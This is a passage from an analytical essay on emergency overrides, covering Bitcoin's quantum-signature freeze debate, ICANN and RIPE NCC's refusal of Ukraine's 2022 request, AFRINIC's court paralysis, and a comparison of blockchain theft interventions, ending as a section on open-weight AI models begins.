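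Waiting for proof would also leave too little time for a fair deadline. SegWit took about 20 months from proposal to activation. If the January drafts moved at the same speed, the new addresses would be ready around September 2028, and BIP-361's five years would end in September 2033, about when the Metaculus forecasters expected the machine. If users began only after someone had forged a signature, they would have to choose between years of theft and a freeze at short notice, which would lock many living owners out of their coins.

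An automatic trigger removes part of this problem, because users would not have to agree on a date or on whose evidence to believe. It would also work whether the attack came from a quantum computer or a mathematical shortcut. But a thief has no reason to set it off, since stealing quietly pays better. Wuille does not expect it ever to go off, and describes it as an upper limit on how long the old signatures could last in the new addresses.

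A trigger based on a shorter, weaker key could give earlier warning, though perhaps only slightly. The number of qubits needed to break a key grows roughly in proportion to its length, so breaking a 192-bit key would take about three-quarters as many as breaking one of Bitcoin's 256-bit keys. If the number of qubits available doubled every two years, the warning would come about ten months before Bitcoin's keys could be broken. If the breakthrough were mathematical, there might be no warning at all.

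Wuille also discusses the developer Sjors Provoost's idea of letting miners with most of the computing power switch off old signatures in the new addresses. Miners could act before a forgery appeared, but Boris Nagaev pointed out in the same thread that faulty wallet software has caused large, mysterious thefts before, and miners might mistake another one for a quantum attack. Wuille replied that a false alarm would make coins more expensive to spend, but nobody would lose any. Provoost worried that miners might not want the responsibility or the political pressure that came with it.

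None of these triggers would cover coins whose owners never move them. Users could attach a tripwire to old addresses too, which would come closer to Saylor's demand for proof. But the owners of those coins never agreed to that condition, and if the freeze began with the next block, it would lock out everyone who had not yet moved their coins. A thief could also steal for months and then trigger the freeze on purpose, locking the remaining old coins and making the stolen ones scarcer.

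## Internet names and addresses: the request to disconnect Russia and the paralysis of AFRINIC

Unlike Bitcoin, which has no official body that could freeze old coins on its users' behalf, the internet has organisations that keep its official lists of names and addresses. They can change an entry without asking every network to install new software. In 2022 Ukraine asked two of them, ICANN and RIPE NCC, to use this power against Russia, and both refused. AFRINIC, the African registry, tried to take addresses back from one of its members and spent years in court, for much of that time without a working board.

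### Who keeps the lists

Computers find one another by numeric IP addresses, and the domain name system translates readable names into these addresses. The root zone, a public list of top-level domains such as .com and .ru, is at the top of this system. ICANN, a non-profit company incorporated in California, coordinates the list, and twelve organisations publish copies of it through 13 root servers, most of which consist of many machines around the world. Five regional registries hand out IP addresses. RIPE NCC, based in Amsterdam, covers Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. AFRINIC is based in Mauritius.

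These bodies do not control the networks that carry traffic. An operator could load a different root list, or accept traffic from an address the registry has assigned to someone else. Operators follow the official lists because a name or number is useful only if it leads everyone to the same place. This is a coordination game, like the choice users face between two chains after a split.

### Ukraine's request

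On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), wrote to ICANN asking it to revoke the Russian domains .ru, .рф and .su, permanently or temporarily. He also asked it to help revoke the certificates browsers use to confirm that sites under those domains are genuine, and to shut down four root server machines in St Petersburg and Moscow. He argued that propaganda websites had made Russia's crimes possible and that Russian attacks on Ukrainian networks were stopping people from communicating. In a parallel letter to RIPE NCC, Ukraine repeated these requests and asked the registry to withdraw the right of all its Russian members to use their IP addresses.

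David Conrad (2022), formerly ICANN's chief technology officer, told a network operators' mailing list that Ukraine's representative probably knew ICANN could not agree to the request. Conrad thought the letter was meant mainly to draw the attention of the people who run the internet to the war.

ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request on 2 March. Zournas (2022) reproduces his reply in *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!*, a post on a blog hostile to ICANN. Marby wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its work on national domains was mostly checking requests from authorised parties in the country concerned. He said that acting on one country's request about another's domains would have "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system, and that people in Russia needed broad access to the internet to get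 reliable information.

RIPE NCC's managing director, Hans Petter Holen (2022), refused the request on 10 March, writing that the registry had no mandate to withdraw the addresses and could not do so unilaterally under its community's policies and Dutch law. He added that operators use the register to see where traffic comes from, so deleting Russian entries would make it harder for them, including those in Ukraine, to decide what to block.

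### What they could have done

| Request | Who had the technical means | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Russia's domains | ICANN, with the company that publishes the root zone | Sites and e-mail under those domains would soon have become very hard to reach from abroad |
| Revoke certificates | The organisations that issued them | Browsers would have warned visitors until the sites obtained new certificates |
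| Shut down root servers in Russia | ICANN, for its own machines only | Slightly slower lookups |
| Withdraw IP addresses | RIPE NCC, in its own register | Little at first, because the holders could have gone on using them |

Marby gave two kinds of reason for refusing. ICANN could not revoke the certificates, because it had not issued them. It did have the means to remove .ru, but Marby wrote that agreed policies "do not provide for ICANN to take unilateral action". He also wrote that no one actor could control the internet or shut it down. That is true of the internet as a whole, but it understates ICANN's power over the root zone.

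An outside authority might have forced ICANN to grant the request. Conrad said the most likely way was an American court order or executive order, though he pointed to a 2014 ruling that a top-level domain could not be seized. The creditors in that case held unpaid judgments against Iran, much like those who later claimed ether on Arbitrum as North Korean property.

### Why refuse a power one has?

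The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN, Ukraine and leveraging Internet identifiers* (2022) called the proposed removal "institutional suicide". The group, which opposed the invasion and supported economic sanctions, argued that ICANN existed to keep the internet's lists out of conflicts between states. It argued that if ICANN's staff could ignore procedures for a good cause, other people would soon ask them to do so for other causes, from censorship to copyright. It thought the community could at least discuss new rules for transferring a misused national domain to another operator, though many operators would resist rules that might later be applied to them.

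The practical danger was that countries would stop relying on the common list. Suppose being cut off would cost a country 100 times as much as keeping its own root system ready for a year. Keeping one ready is then worthwhile if the yearly chance of removal exceeds 1%. The ratio is invented, but it shows how a small doubt about ICANN could be enough to make countries prepare. A spare root does no harm while it matches the official one, but it makes leaving easier. According to Conrad, Russia had already been testing how to operate while disconnected.

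ten Oever, Perarnaud and colleagues (2024), in *Sanctions and infrastructural ideologies*, are more critical of the refusals. They point out that ICANN and RIPE NCC pride themselves on long community consultations, yet their leaders answered Ukraine without one. Olive (2022), in *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*, sent ICANN's community leaders the reply the day after its date, "for transparency". ten Oever and colleagues also observe that RIPE NCC was promising undisrupted service to Russia while Russia was attacking Ukraine's communications.

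The complaint about procedure is only partly convincing. Leaders who have no authority to remove a country's domain do not need a consultation to say so. But they also declared that their organisations should stay neutral in war, which members could reasonably have expected to discuss. And RIPE NCC's members, unlike its managers, could have adopted a different policy on addresses.

RIPE NCC stayed neutral but still helped Ukraine in smaller ways. Holen promised that Ukrainian members would keep their addresses even if the war left them unable to pay their bills or complete certain paperwork, a modest exception to the ordinary rules that took nothing from anyone else.

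### Neutrality under European law

RIPE NCC is a Dutch organisation and must obey European Union sanctions. The Dutch foreign ministry treats the registration of IP addresses as an economic resource, so a sanctioned holder cannot obtain more addresses or transfer those it has. RIPE NCC (2026) explains in its third-quarter sanctions report that it freezes "the registration (not the use)" of the addresses, so the holder stays connected.

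The July 2026 report lists 41 holders whose registrations RIPE NCC had frozen or put on hold. Together they have about 4.83 million IPv4 addresses, the older and scarcer kind. Thirty-two of the holders are Iranian. Only four are Russian, and they have 1,024 of the addresses, about 0.02%.

The Russian figure is low partly because the EU adopted an exemption in June 2022 for resources strictly necessary to communications services, including those in Russia. As ten Oever and colleagues observe, European governments chose not to interfere with the connections between networks. RIPE NCC's neutrality therefore depends partly on a government decision it does not control, and also on its banks. Athina Fragkouli, writing for RIPE NCC, reported that the registry began invoicing exempt members only after the banks had clarified whether they could accept the payments.

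The EU acted against websites instead. From March 2022 it ordered internet providers to block Russian state media, starting with RT and Sputnik, but did not tell them how. When ten Oever and colleagues tested networks across the EU, they found large differences between countries and providers. Visitors saw a page saying the site was blocked at only 32 of the 125 measurement points where the team detected blocking through the naming system. Copies of banned sites were often still available under new names.

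### The engineers' alternative

On the day of RIPE NCC's refusal, about three dozen signatories published *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (Groothuis, Woodcock and colleagues, 2022). They included network engineers, researchers, members of the European Parliament, an ICANN director and a RIPE NCC board member. Ten Oever also signed, so he had already backed a different response when he later criticized the refusals.

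The signatories agreed that disconnecting a whole population was disproportionate. Almost all users of the Russian domains were civilians, and the armed forces were unlikely to depend on foreign name servers. But the signatories also thought the internet's institutions should not dismiss a humanitarian crisis by considering only their own members' interests. They proposed a small new group that would decide, openly and by consensus, whether to list addresses and domain names belonging to military and propaganda agencies. Networks could then subscribe to the list and block whatever was on it, as they already do with lists of spammers.

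The signatories also considered a more forceful method, which was to change the cryptographic records that registries keep of which network may use which addresses. Many large networks automatically reject routes that contradict these records, so changing them could have cut off a Russian military network quickly, precisely and reversibly. The signatories rejected this as an "unacceptable risk", because operators might abandon the security system if it were used to enforce sanctions, leaving the whole internet less secure.

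Woodcock (2022), in *The role of Internet governance in sanctions*, expected the blocklist to be empty "99% of the time". Bill Woodcock runs Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure. On the same mailing list, the engineer Randy Bush (2022) asked "who will we censor and ostracize next?", though he said he would probably close his own small services to Russian users. His position is consistent because an operator who blocks a network decides only for that operator, while the people who maintain a shared blocklist tell everyone what to block. Woodcock replied that restricting the blocklist to military and propaganda networks would prevent abuse.

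Karrenberg (2022), in *statement on infrastructure governance sanctions regime*, praised the analysis of past sanctions but thought "voluntary" mechanisms did not follow from it. The human rights technologist Mallory Knodel (2022) told Woodcock that their exchange demonstrated a lack of consensus. This was a serious problem because the proposal's authority was supposed to come from consensus. Networks could have chosen whether to participate, but the people on the list would have had no say, and a single operator can find it hard to ignore a widely used list.

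By August 2022 Woodcock was promoting an Internet Sanctions Project, which, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, would translate governments' sanctions into a form that network equipment could read. He said that providers wanted to comply with the law and that governments wanted them to carry out sanctions as intended. The project addressed the kind of confusion that ten Oever and colleagues later measured in Europe, but its authority came from a different source, because governments would choose the targets.

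There is little sign that networks ever adopted a list based on the engineers' own judgements. IPinfo's *Autonomous System details* shows a network number registered for the website sanctions.net on 5 April 2022, less than four weeks after the proposal. The number is now inactive, with no addresses or connections. This is weak evidence, since the listing does not identify the owner and someone could distribute a list without using this number.

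### AFRINIC and Cloud Innovation

AFRINIC's crisis began when it tried to take back one company's addresses, roughly what Ukraine wanted RIPE NCC to do to every Russian member. Between 2013 and 2016, AFRINIC had assigned about 6.2 million IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles and run by the businessman Lu Heng. Cloud Innovation leased many of them to customers outside Africa. Other regions were running out of IPv4 addresses, and buyers paid tens of dollars for each. At $30 apiece, the company's addresses would be worth about $186 million.

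In 2019 it emerged that an AFRINIC insider had misappropriated millions of other addresses, and the registry began to check how members used theirs. It accused Cloud Innovation of breaching its membership agreement and in 2021 moved to take back the company's addresses. Cloud Innovation obtained court orders in Mauritius to stop the registry. That July, a judge also froze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts in connection with the company's claim for damages. The freeze lasted about three months.

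Court orders then delayed board elections in 2022, and as directors' terms ran out, too few remained to take valid decisions. AFRINIC also lost its chief executive. In September 2023 a court appointed a receiver, whose main task was to organise an election. Members did not vote until June 2025, under a second receiver. He halted the election over a disputed power of attorney, a document authorising someone to vote for a member, and then annulled the vote. In July, Cloud Innovation asked the court to wind up AFRINIC. Another election in September 2025 produced eight directors, the first full board in about three years, but did not settle the litigation.

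Cloud Innovation argued that its agreement did not confine the addresses to Africa, that its customers' services depended on them, and that a registry should record who holds addresses without policing the holders' business. If it was right about the contract, AFRINIC was threatening to destroy a large business without good grounds, and going to court was the proper response. AFRINIC's supporters answered that the registry had assigned scarce addresses to serve African networks, and that a member should not profit from renting them elsewhere.

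But the remedies did far more than protect Cloud Innovation's addresses while a judge considered the contract. AFRINIC had its legal seat, bank accounts and board in one jurisdiction, so an order there could stop the whole organisation without anyone having to win a majority of its votes, the way Sun had on Steem. Members in more than fifty countries could not simply elect a new board, because the elections were in dispute too. ICANN could not easily appoint a replacement registry either, because its 2001 policy described how to recognise a new registry but not how to remove a failed one.

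Existing addresses kept working throughout, because operators could still use the register while nobody could change AFRINIC's policies. This limited the damage to ordinary users but also made the paralysis easier to tolerate for years.

RIPE NCC is just as dependent on Dutch courts as AFRINIC is on those of Mauritius. By refusing Ukraine's request, it avoided giving hundreds of Russian members, most of whom had broken none of its rules, a reason to sue it in the Netherlands. But a registry cannot avoid every such dispute, because it must sometimes act against members who obtain addresses by fraud. It can prepare by keeping reserves that a single court order cannot freeze, sending contract disputes to arbitration and letting directors stay until their successors take office. Such extensions would need a time limit, or a board that had lost its members' support could use a lawsuit to remain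 in power.

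## When overrides were accepted: the cases compared

AFRINIC failed to take back one company's addresses over years of litigation, whereas Sui's validators voted within a week of a theft to take $162 million from the thief. The table compares these two cases with the others, including requests that people refused.

| Case | At stake | Who acted first, and how soon | Who ratified it, and turnout | Did the network split? | Did the power remain? |
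|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 2010 | 184 billion false coins | Nakamoto and a few helpers, in under 7 hours | No vote; users installed the repair | For 51 blocks | No standing power |
| Bitcoin, 2013 | An accidental split | Developers and a large pool, in about an hour | No vote; miners switched | For 24 blocks | No standing power |
| Ethereum, The DAO, 2016 | 3.6 million ether | Developers; the fork came after 33 days | Coin vote with 5.5% of ether; about 85% of miners followed | Permanently | Only through new software; not used since |
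| Ethereum, Parity, 2018 | 514,000 frozen ether | Nobody | Coin vote, 55% against | No | As above |
| Steem, February 2020 | Founding stake, about 20% of coins | Elected producers, 9 days after its sale | No vote | Yes, in March | Yes; their opponents used it in May |
| AFRINIC, 2021 | 6.2 million addresses | The registry; a court stopped it | No vote | No | In dispute |
| ICANN and RIPE NCC, 2022 | Russia's names and addresses | Both refused, in 2 and 10 days | No vote | No | Yes |
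| Sui, 2025 | $162 million | Validators, soon after the theft | Stake vote, 90.9% in favour | No | Yes |
| Gnosis Chain, 2025 | $9.4 million | Bridge board and validators; the fork came after 7 weeks | Validators, by choosing software | Not lastingly | Until the validators retire |
| StakeWise, 2025 | $20.7 million | Emergency group of seven, the same night | Members, a month later, on the payout only | No | Members voted to give it up |
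| Arbitrum, April 2026 | 30,766 ether | Security council, in about 2 days | Token holders | No | Yes; used again in October |
| Bitcoin, BIP-110, 2026 | Files stored in blocks | Node operators, on a preset date | 2.5% of blocks signalled support | Yes, a tiny branch | No |
| Tether and Circle, October 2026 | $2.6 billion in dollar tokens | The issuers, in about 40 minutes | Nobody; a court order followed | No | Yes |
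| Arbitrum, October 2026 | About $30 million | Security council, in about 4 hours | Token holders; 1.6% of all ARB in favour by 2 December | No | Yes |

An override counts as accepted here if the people who run the network carried it out and no lasting group split off because of it. Bitcoin's two repairs and the recoveries on Sui and Gnosis Chain meet that test. The DAO fork prevailed but split Ethereum permanently, and Steem's freeze led to a takeover and a split. The test is of little use for Arbitrum, Tether or Circle, because their users had nothing to install and so had no chance to refuse.

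### Six explanations

Agreement about what had gone wrong best fits the outcomes in the table. Nobody in 2010 thought the 184 billion coins were genuine, and nobody on Sui argued that the thief was entitled to the $162 million. The lasting splits followed disputes over whether anything had gone wrong. Ethereum's users disagreed about whether the attacker had stolen the ether or merely used the program as written, and Steem's users disagreed about whether the coins Sun had bought came with a promise attached. Parity fits less well, because everyone could see that its users had lost access to their ether by accident, yet the community left it locked. Agreement seems to prevent a split, but it does not give people a reason to override the rules.

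Time to deliberate explains much less. Bitcoin's users had only hours to decide in 2010 and stayed together, while Ethereum's had 33 days in 2016 and split. The block size dispute lasted two years and also ended in a split. Delay did improve some of the overrides. It gave computer scientists time to find the flaw in Ethereum's soft fork before the fork took effect. On Sui, it gave developers time to replace a general bypass of the signature check with an exception for two published transactions.

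A narrow target probably made the override on Sui easier to accept, since bystanders have less reason to object when an override doesn't affect them. Steem's producers also limited their freeze to five accounts and twelve kinds of transaction, but it provoked the most bitter of these conflicts. Narrowing the freeze did not answer Sun's own claim to his coins. Unlike the thief on Sui, he had paid for them and had allies at the exchanges.

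Votes accompanied several accepted overrides, but Bitcoin's users accepted overrides in 2010 and 2013 without one. On Steem a vote made matters worse, because Sun won it largely with exchange customers' coins. Still, a vote can change how people regard a power such as freezing funds. Elem and Talmon describe how Bybit examined 166 blockchains for this ability and counted VeChain among those with hidden freezing powers. VeChain disputed this, replying that its validators enforce a blocklist that its community approved by vote in December 2019, after a theft. The blocklist would freeze the thief's coins with or without a vote, but VeChain evidently thought its users would care who had authorised it.

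Interested parties sometimes showed restraint. The Sui Foundation left its stake out of the count, and two Bitcoin pools gave up income in 2013. In the DAO fork, by contrast, several prominent supporters had ties to the fund and did not declare their holdings, but most miners still followed. At Steem, restraint did not last. The founding company had promised to keep its stake out of elections, but that promise ended in practice when the company changed owners.

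The ability to leave did not make overrides acceptable on Steem or Gnosis Chain. Steem's override went badly even though users could copy nearly everything they valued to a new network, while Gnosis Chain's went well even though validators who refused the fork faced penalties. Leaving also distorts the evidence, since the people who stay look more united than the whole group was. For some assets, leaving is difficult. Weeks and Kharif (2026), in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*, report that Tether's and Circle's main tokens make up 86% of all dollar tokens in circulation, so a holder who dislikes both companies' powers has few other dollar tokens to move to.

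Two conditions together fit the cases better than any single explanation. First, the override takes nothing from anyone whose claim a sizeable group recognises. Second, enough participants expect to lose if nobody acts. Bitcoin's repairs met both conditions, as did the recovery on Gnosis Chain, where the theft came to almost 7% of deposits. The DAO fork met the second but only partly met the first. Steem's freeze failed the first, and Parity's request failed the second. Because this rule was drawn from the same handful of cases, they cannot confirm it. It also applies only where many people have to cooperate, so it does not cover Arbitrum, where nine council members could move the stolen coins regardless of what anyone else expected to lose.

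### A larger sample

In a wider comparison, Elem and Talmon classify emergency powers by scope (how much an override stops) and authority (who can trigger it).

| Scope | What stops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Everything on the chain | BNB Chain's validators stopped making blocks in October 2022 after a $570 million theft |
| Asset | One coin or token | Gnosis Chain's bridge board kept several tokens from leaving |
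| Protocol | One application | Balancer paused its newer pools in November 2025 |
| Module | One function of an application | The lender MakerDAO restricted a facility for exchanging USDC in March 2023, when that token fell below a dollar |
| Account | Particular addresses | Sui's validators ignored the thief's two addresses |

The other axis runs from a fixed set of key holders, to a council with limited powers, to a vote or similarly broad process. The two axes separate questions that people often treat as one, since a few people can make a narrow intervention and a whole community can vote for a sweeping one.

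Cases do not always fit neatly into one category. Elem and Talmon classify the recovery on Sui as a mixture, with a freeze by a council followed by a vote. They attribute BNB Chain's halt to key holders, although validators coordinated among themselves in both cases. These classifications can affect the results when a category contains only a few cases.

The study starts from 705 losses between 2016 and 2026. Elem and Talmon exclude 104 in which no emergency power could have helped, such as frauds and the collapse of the Terra currency system. The other 601 totaled $9.60 billion, and somebody intervened in 130 of them. Those 130 totaled $7.51 billion, an average of about $58 million, while the 471 without an intervention averaged $4.4 million. As on Ethereum, a large loss was much more likely to bring a response than a small one.

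Fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses, so an emergency power is worth having mainly for rare, very large thefts. Elem and Talmon say the losses follow a power law, in which a few huge values dominate, but the test they cite gives a probability below 0.001, which would normally count against the fit. The 80% figure does not depend on the losses following a power law.

The median times already mentioned come from 52 interventions that they examined closely.

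| Who triggered it | Cases | Median time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote | 5 | days or weeks | 87.8% |

None of the five votes clearly stopped a theft in progress, although voting, the slowest method, seems to have the best record. The five cases are the DAO fork (100%), Sui (73%), Gnosis Chain (100%), VeChain (66%) and MakerDAO's 2023 response (100%). On Sui and Gnosis Chain, validators had frozen the coins before the vote. Sui's score is roughly the $162 million they froze divided by the $220 million stolen, so it reflects what the freeze saved. In 2016, the DAO's waiting period had likewise kept the coins from being moved before the vote. MakerDAO was adjusting its settings in a market panic, not responding to a theft.

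The sample also leaves out failed requests, because it includes only interventions that took place. If Parity's refused repair counted as a sixth vote with a score of zero, the average would drop to 73.2%. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that the voted group is small and mixed, and say its score reflects recovery more than containment. They conclude that networks should use fast powers to contain a theft and votes to make lasting changes. That advice is sensible, but the individual cases support it more than the percentages do.

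The study's figure for councils, 60 to 90 minutes, is also fragile. BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH* dates the theft to April 18, 2026, and the council's response to shortly before midnight on April 20, about two days later. The council secured about $71 million of the $292 million stolen, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The study's figure also leaves out the time before someone raises the alarm, which was six days after the $625 million theft from the Ronin network in March 2022.

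Narrow interventions did slightly better than broad ones. Those aimed at an account or a single function had an average success of 43.5% and a median time of 90 minutes, compared with 40.4% and 114 minutes for those that stopped an application or a whole network. With 52 cases, the gap is too small to prove much, but there is no sign that narrow interventions are slower.

A forum post about the research, *Legitimate Overrides*, adds that the success rate of interventions rose from 10.9% in 2024 to 82.5% in 2025, and infers that the industry is becoming more professional. That may be right, but so few incidents account for most of the losses that one or two good recoveries can greatly change a year's figure.

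### Measuring acceptance by machine

Elem and Talmon tested whether communities accepted the interventions by running 271 forum and Twitter posts through a program that uses a list of words to score text from −1 (hostile) to +1 (favourable). They report an average of +0.028 and suggest that communities tend to accept interventions.

The average does not support this. It is the mean of ten group averages, and the groups range from three posts about Gnosis Chain to 50 from general Twitter discussions. Counting every post equally lowers the score to about +0.007, which is effectively neutral. Supportive posts also tend to mention thefts and attacks, so a program that scores individual words may score them as hostile. The differences between groups are a little more informative. Posts about StakeWise's recovery averaged +0.210, while those about an intervention at the lender Aave averaged −0.201.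 But people who write posts are a small and unusual part of a network's users, and a better measure would be what users did afterwards, such as whether they withdrew their money.

### What an emergency power costs

In symbols, Elem and Talmon's cost formula is

*C* + Σ *p* (*T* × *d* + *B*)

where *C* is the standing cost, *p* the probability of each kind of incident, *T* the time to contain it, *d* the loss per minute and *B* the disruption to others.

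Suppose there is a 5% chance of an incident that costs $0.5 million a minute, up to a maximum of $200 million, and that any intervention disrupts other users by $2 million. The figures are invented, and the maximum is an addition to the formula, which would otherwise charge a week-long vote with a loss of $5 billion. In millions of dollars:

| | Key holders | Council | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing cost | 4 | 1 | 0 |
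| Time to contain | 30 minutes | 75 minutes | days |
| Loss in an incident | 15 | 37.5 | 200 |
| Expected cost | 4 + 0.05 × 17 = 4.85 | 1 + 0.05 × 39.5 = 2.98 | 0.05 × 202 = 10.1 |

The council is cheapest, but if the key holders' standing cost fell from $4 million to $2 million, their total would be $2.85 million, making them cheaper than the council. The ranking therefore depends on the standing cost, which is the hardest number to measure. Elem and Talmon estimate it by multiplying a network's market value by a discount for the loss of trust and by one minus the average sentiment score. Doubtful readings of forum posts can thus change the estimate greatly, and replacing StakeWise's score with Aave's would raise the standing cost by about half.

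The cheapest system also depends on the chance of an incident. With the original standing costs, a vote alone is cheapest if the chance is below about 0.6%, and key holders are cheapest if it is above about 13%. A young network full of untested programs and an old one that mostly handles simple payments could reasonably choose different systems.

The formula leaves out two things that mattered in the cases. It treats disruption as a single shock however long a freeze lasts, which suits a pause of an hour or two but not the seven weeks that victims on Gnosis Chain waited for their money. It also has no separate term for misuse, such as the seizure of coins on Steem. A 1% chance that someone captures a network's emergency power and does $300 million of damage with it would add $3 million to the expected cost. If the council's power could be captured but the key holders' could not, that would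 be enough to make the council in the example more expensive than the key holders.

### Who decides on the exception?

The formula assumes that a designer chooses a system in advance. Nobody had done this for Ethereum in 2016, and Reijers and colleagues ask who was in charge then. They draw on a dispute between two jurists of the 1920s and 1930s. Hans Kelsen thought that a legal rule is valid because a higher rule authorises it, and that this chain of rules ends in a "basic norm" that everyone presupposes, so the law does not depend on any person's will. A blockchain is similar in that nodes accept a transaction because it satisfies the protocol rules, regardless of who sent it or what it is for.

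Carl Schmitt replied that rules work only in normal conditions. He argued that somebody has to decide when conditions are no longer normal and what to do about it, and that this person is the real sovereign. Schmitt later supported the Nazis, and Reijers and colleagues use his criticism without endorsing his politics.

They find the same pattern in the DAO fork. The theft disrupted normal conditions, and no procedure existed for dealing with it. Developers in a closed channel treated the theft as an emergency and tried to get exchanges to stop trading. The Ethereum Foundation set the terms of the coin vote, including the block at which the count would end, and developers wrote the new software. On this reading, people who installed the software were legitimising a decision that others had made for them rather than really choosing.

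The argument is right that a small group controlled the agenda. Nobody else chose the options, and voters had about a day's notice that their votes would set the default. But insiders could not always get their way, so it is odd to call them sovereign. Miners dropped the developers' soft fork within hours of learning about its flaw. Two years later, people close to the centre of Ethereum failed to get Parity's ether released. Reijers and colleagues also say that the fork created a new legal order, but Ethereum has made no comparable exception in the ten years since.

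They acknowledge that Ethereum had no president or judge to whom emergency powers could pass, and that its users could leave far more easily than the citizens of a state. But they argue that leaving becomes less voluntary as people have more to lose by it. Later events support this argument, because if Ethereum split today, one side would be left with dollar tokens that nobody would redeem.

Schmitt also complained that organised private interests can easily take over an order made only of procedures, with no shared idea of the common good. In 2018, Reijers and colleagues applied this argument to Ethereum's developers, mining pools and exchanges. Steem became a clearer example in 2020, when Sun and three exchanges took over the network by following its voting procedure exactly.

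### Overlapping authorities

Elinor Ostrom's work suggests a different reading. She studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users managed without dividing them into private property or handing them to a central government. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the arrangements that lasted usually let users help change the rules, relied on monitors who answered to those users, and punished first offences lightly. Larger systems consisted of smaller groups nested inside wider ones. Ostrom called an arrangement "polycentric" if it had many formally independent centres of decision.

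A network's reputation for keeping its rules is a shared resource of this kind. A victim gets the whole benefit of an exception, while the loss of trust harms every user a little, so each victim has a reason to ask for more exceptions than are good for the group. Freezing coins first and transferring them only after wider consent also resembles Ostrom's mild first penalties.

Her account fits the Binance theft better than Schmitt's does. No single sovereign emerged that night. Tether and Circle could stop their own tokens, Arbitrum's council could move coins on one network, and a court could bind companies but not the holder of the bitcoin. According to Weeks and Kharif, Tether and Circle acted at the request of both Binance and the American government. Until recently, Circle had waited for a court order before freezing anything, and the order often came too late. Because these authorities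 were independent, some of the money could be stopped even though nobody could stop all of it, and if one had failed, the others could still have acted. Schmitt's question still applies to each token separately, because Tether alone decides when USDT needs an exception.

The analogy has limits. The farmers and fishers in Ostrom's studies could usually see who was taking too much, but this is harder on a blockchain, where one person can open any number of accounts. Graduated penalties work poorly against a thief who needs to succeed only once and never returns. Overlap can also leave too many authorities deciding the same claim. The ether that Arbitrum's council froze in April became the subject of a token vote, a court's restraining notice and a claim by North Korea's creditors. Most victims, unlike Binance, also cannot afford to hire lawyers and approach every authority in turn.

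### Expiry dates

Both readings raise the question of how to limit an emergency power once it exists. In the table, most of the standing powers outlived the events that prompted their use. StakeWise's members were unusual in voting to give theirs up. Governments also find emergency powers hard to limit. Elem and Talmon mention that Israel has repeatedly renewed the state of emergency it declared in 1948, partly because other laws depend on it.

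A sunset clause makes a power lapse on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Balancer put such a clause on the power to pause its pools. This hurt users in November 2025, when a thief emptied the older pools after the power to pause them had lapsed. Balancer's team could still pause the newer pools, and did so in time.

Elem and Talmon suggest that a power to pause should lapse only after the program has passed set tests, such as a mathematical proof that it behaves as intended or a long period in which paid bug hunters find nothing serious. They also want councils to seek a new mandate at regular intervals. Tests make sense for a power that guards against faulty code, though someone other than the power's holders should judge whether the code has passed. A regular vote is a better safeguard for a power to take coins from thieves, because thefts will never stop and the power therefore has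 no natural end.

Cardano, a blockchain with a written constitution, is an example of a network that uses fixed terms. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (Talmon and Elem, 2026) describes a committee that checks whether proposals comply with the constitution. Its first seven members had terms of about a year, and five had to agree to approve a proposal. Voters can remove the whole committee through a motion of no confidence, which needs 67% of the voting power held by elected delegates and 51% of the voting power held by the operators who produce blocks. The committee restrains other people's decisions and does not freeze coins itself, but the same terms would suit a security council.

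Fixed terms are also risky because a body's mandate can end before its replacement is in place. Once Cardano's voters remove the committee, proposals that need its approval have to wait for a new committee. AFRINIC lost its working board when its directors' terms ran out. A council whose mandate lapses should immediately lose the power to transfer coins but keep the power to stop a theft for a short, fixed period.

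### Published criteria

After the council's intervention in April, a commenter in the Arbitrum forum thread *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) supported it but objected that there was "no published criteria for when this power can be triggered". The commenter wanted a policy on what justifies bypassing a vote and who may ask for it, and a compulsory report after each use. De Filippi and colleagues had similarly recommended in 2024 that networks define when, if ever, anyone may invoke an exception. Arbitrum's constitution already required an explanation afterwards, but it let the council judge what counted as an emergency. The council acted again six months after the April intervention.

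Gnosis came closer to doing this. On a community call in January 2026, its co-founder Friederike Ernst listed factors its team might weigh, including the type of attack, whether it was new, whether the program had been audited and what share of the network's deposits was affected. Elem and Talmon proposed turning these into published thresholds and a weighted score, set before the next theft.

Small victims would benefit most, because they could point to a rule instead of relying on their connections. They now face obstacles even where a vote is possible. On Arbitrum, for example, a proposal needs the backing of at least 1 million delegated ARB before it can go to a binding vote, according to 品傳媒.

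Thieves could also use a precise threshold to work out how much they can take. If Gnosis Chain had promised to intervene only above 5% of its $138 million in deposits, a thief could have stopped at $6.8 million and kept it. A score with several factors is harder to exploit, but it depends more on the scorer's judgement. General rules may also be harder to adopt than a single exception, as the 2018 dispute over Ethereum's proposed standard form for recovery requests showed.

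Most of these problems don't arise with criteria for who decides, how long a freeze may last and what the deciders must publish, because a thief gains little from knowing such criteria. A network could adopt these criteria first and leave the size of a qualifying loss to judgement, provided that it also publishes its reasons when it refuses an override. Victims of small losses could then at least compare their treatment with Binance's.

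## Open-weight AI models: what can still be decided after release

In the earlier cases, an override mattered because many people relied on the same record, but users of an open-weight AI model share no such record. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces. Someone who has the file can use the model without the developer's permission, even after the developer has withdrawn it.

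### What users share

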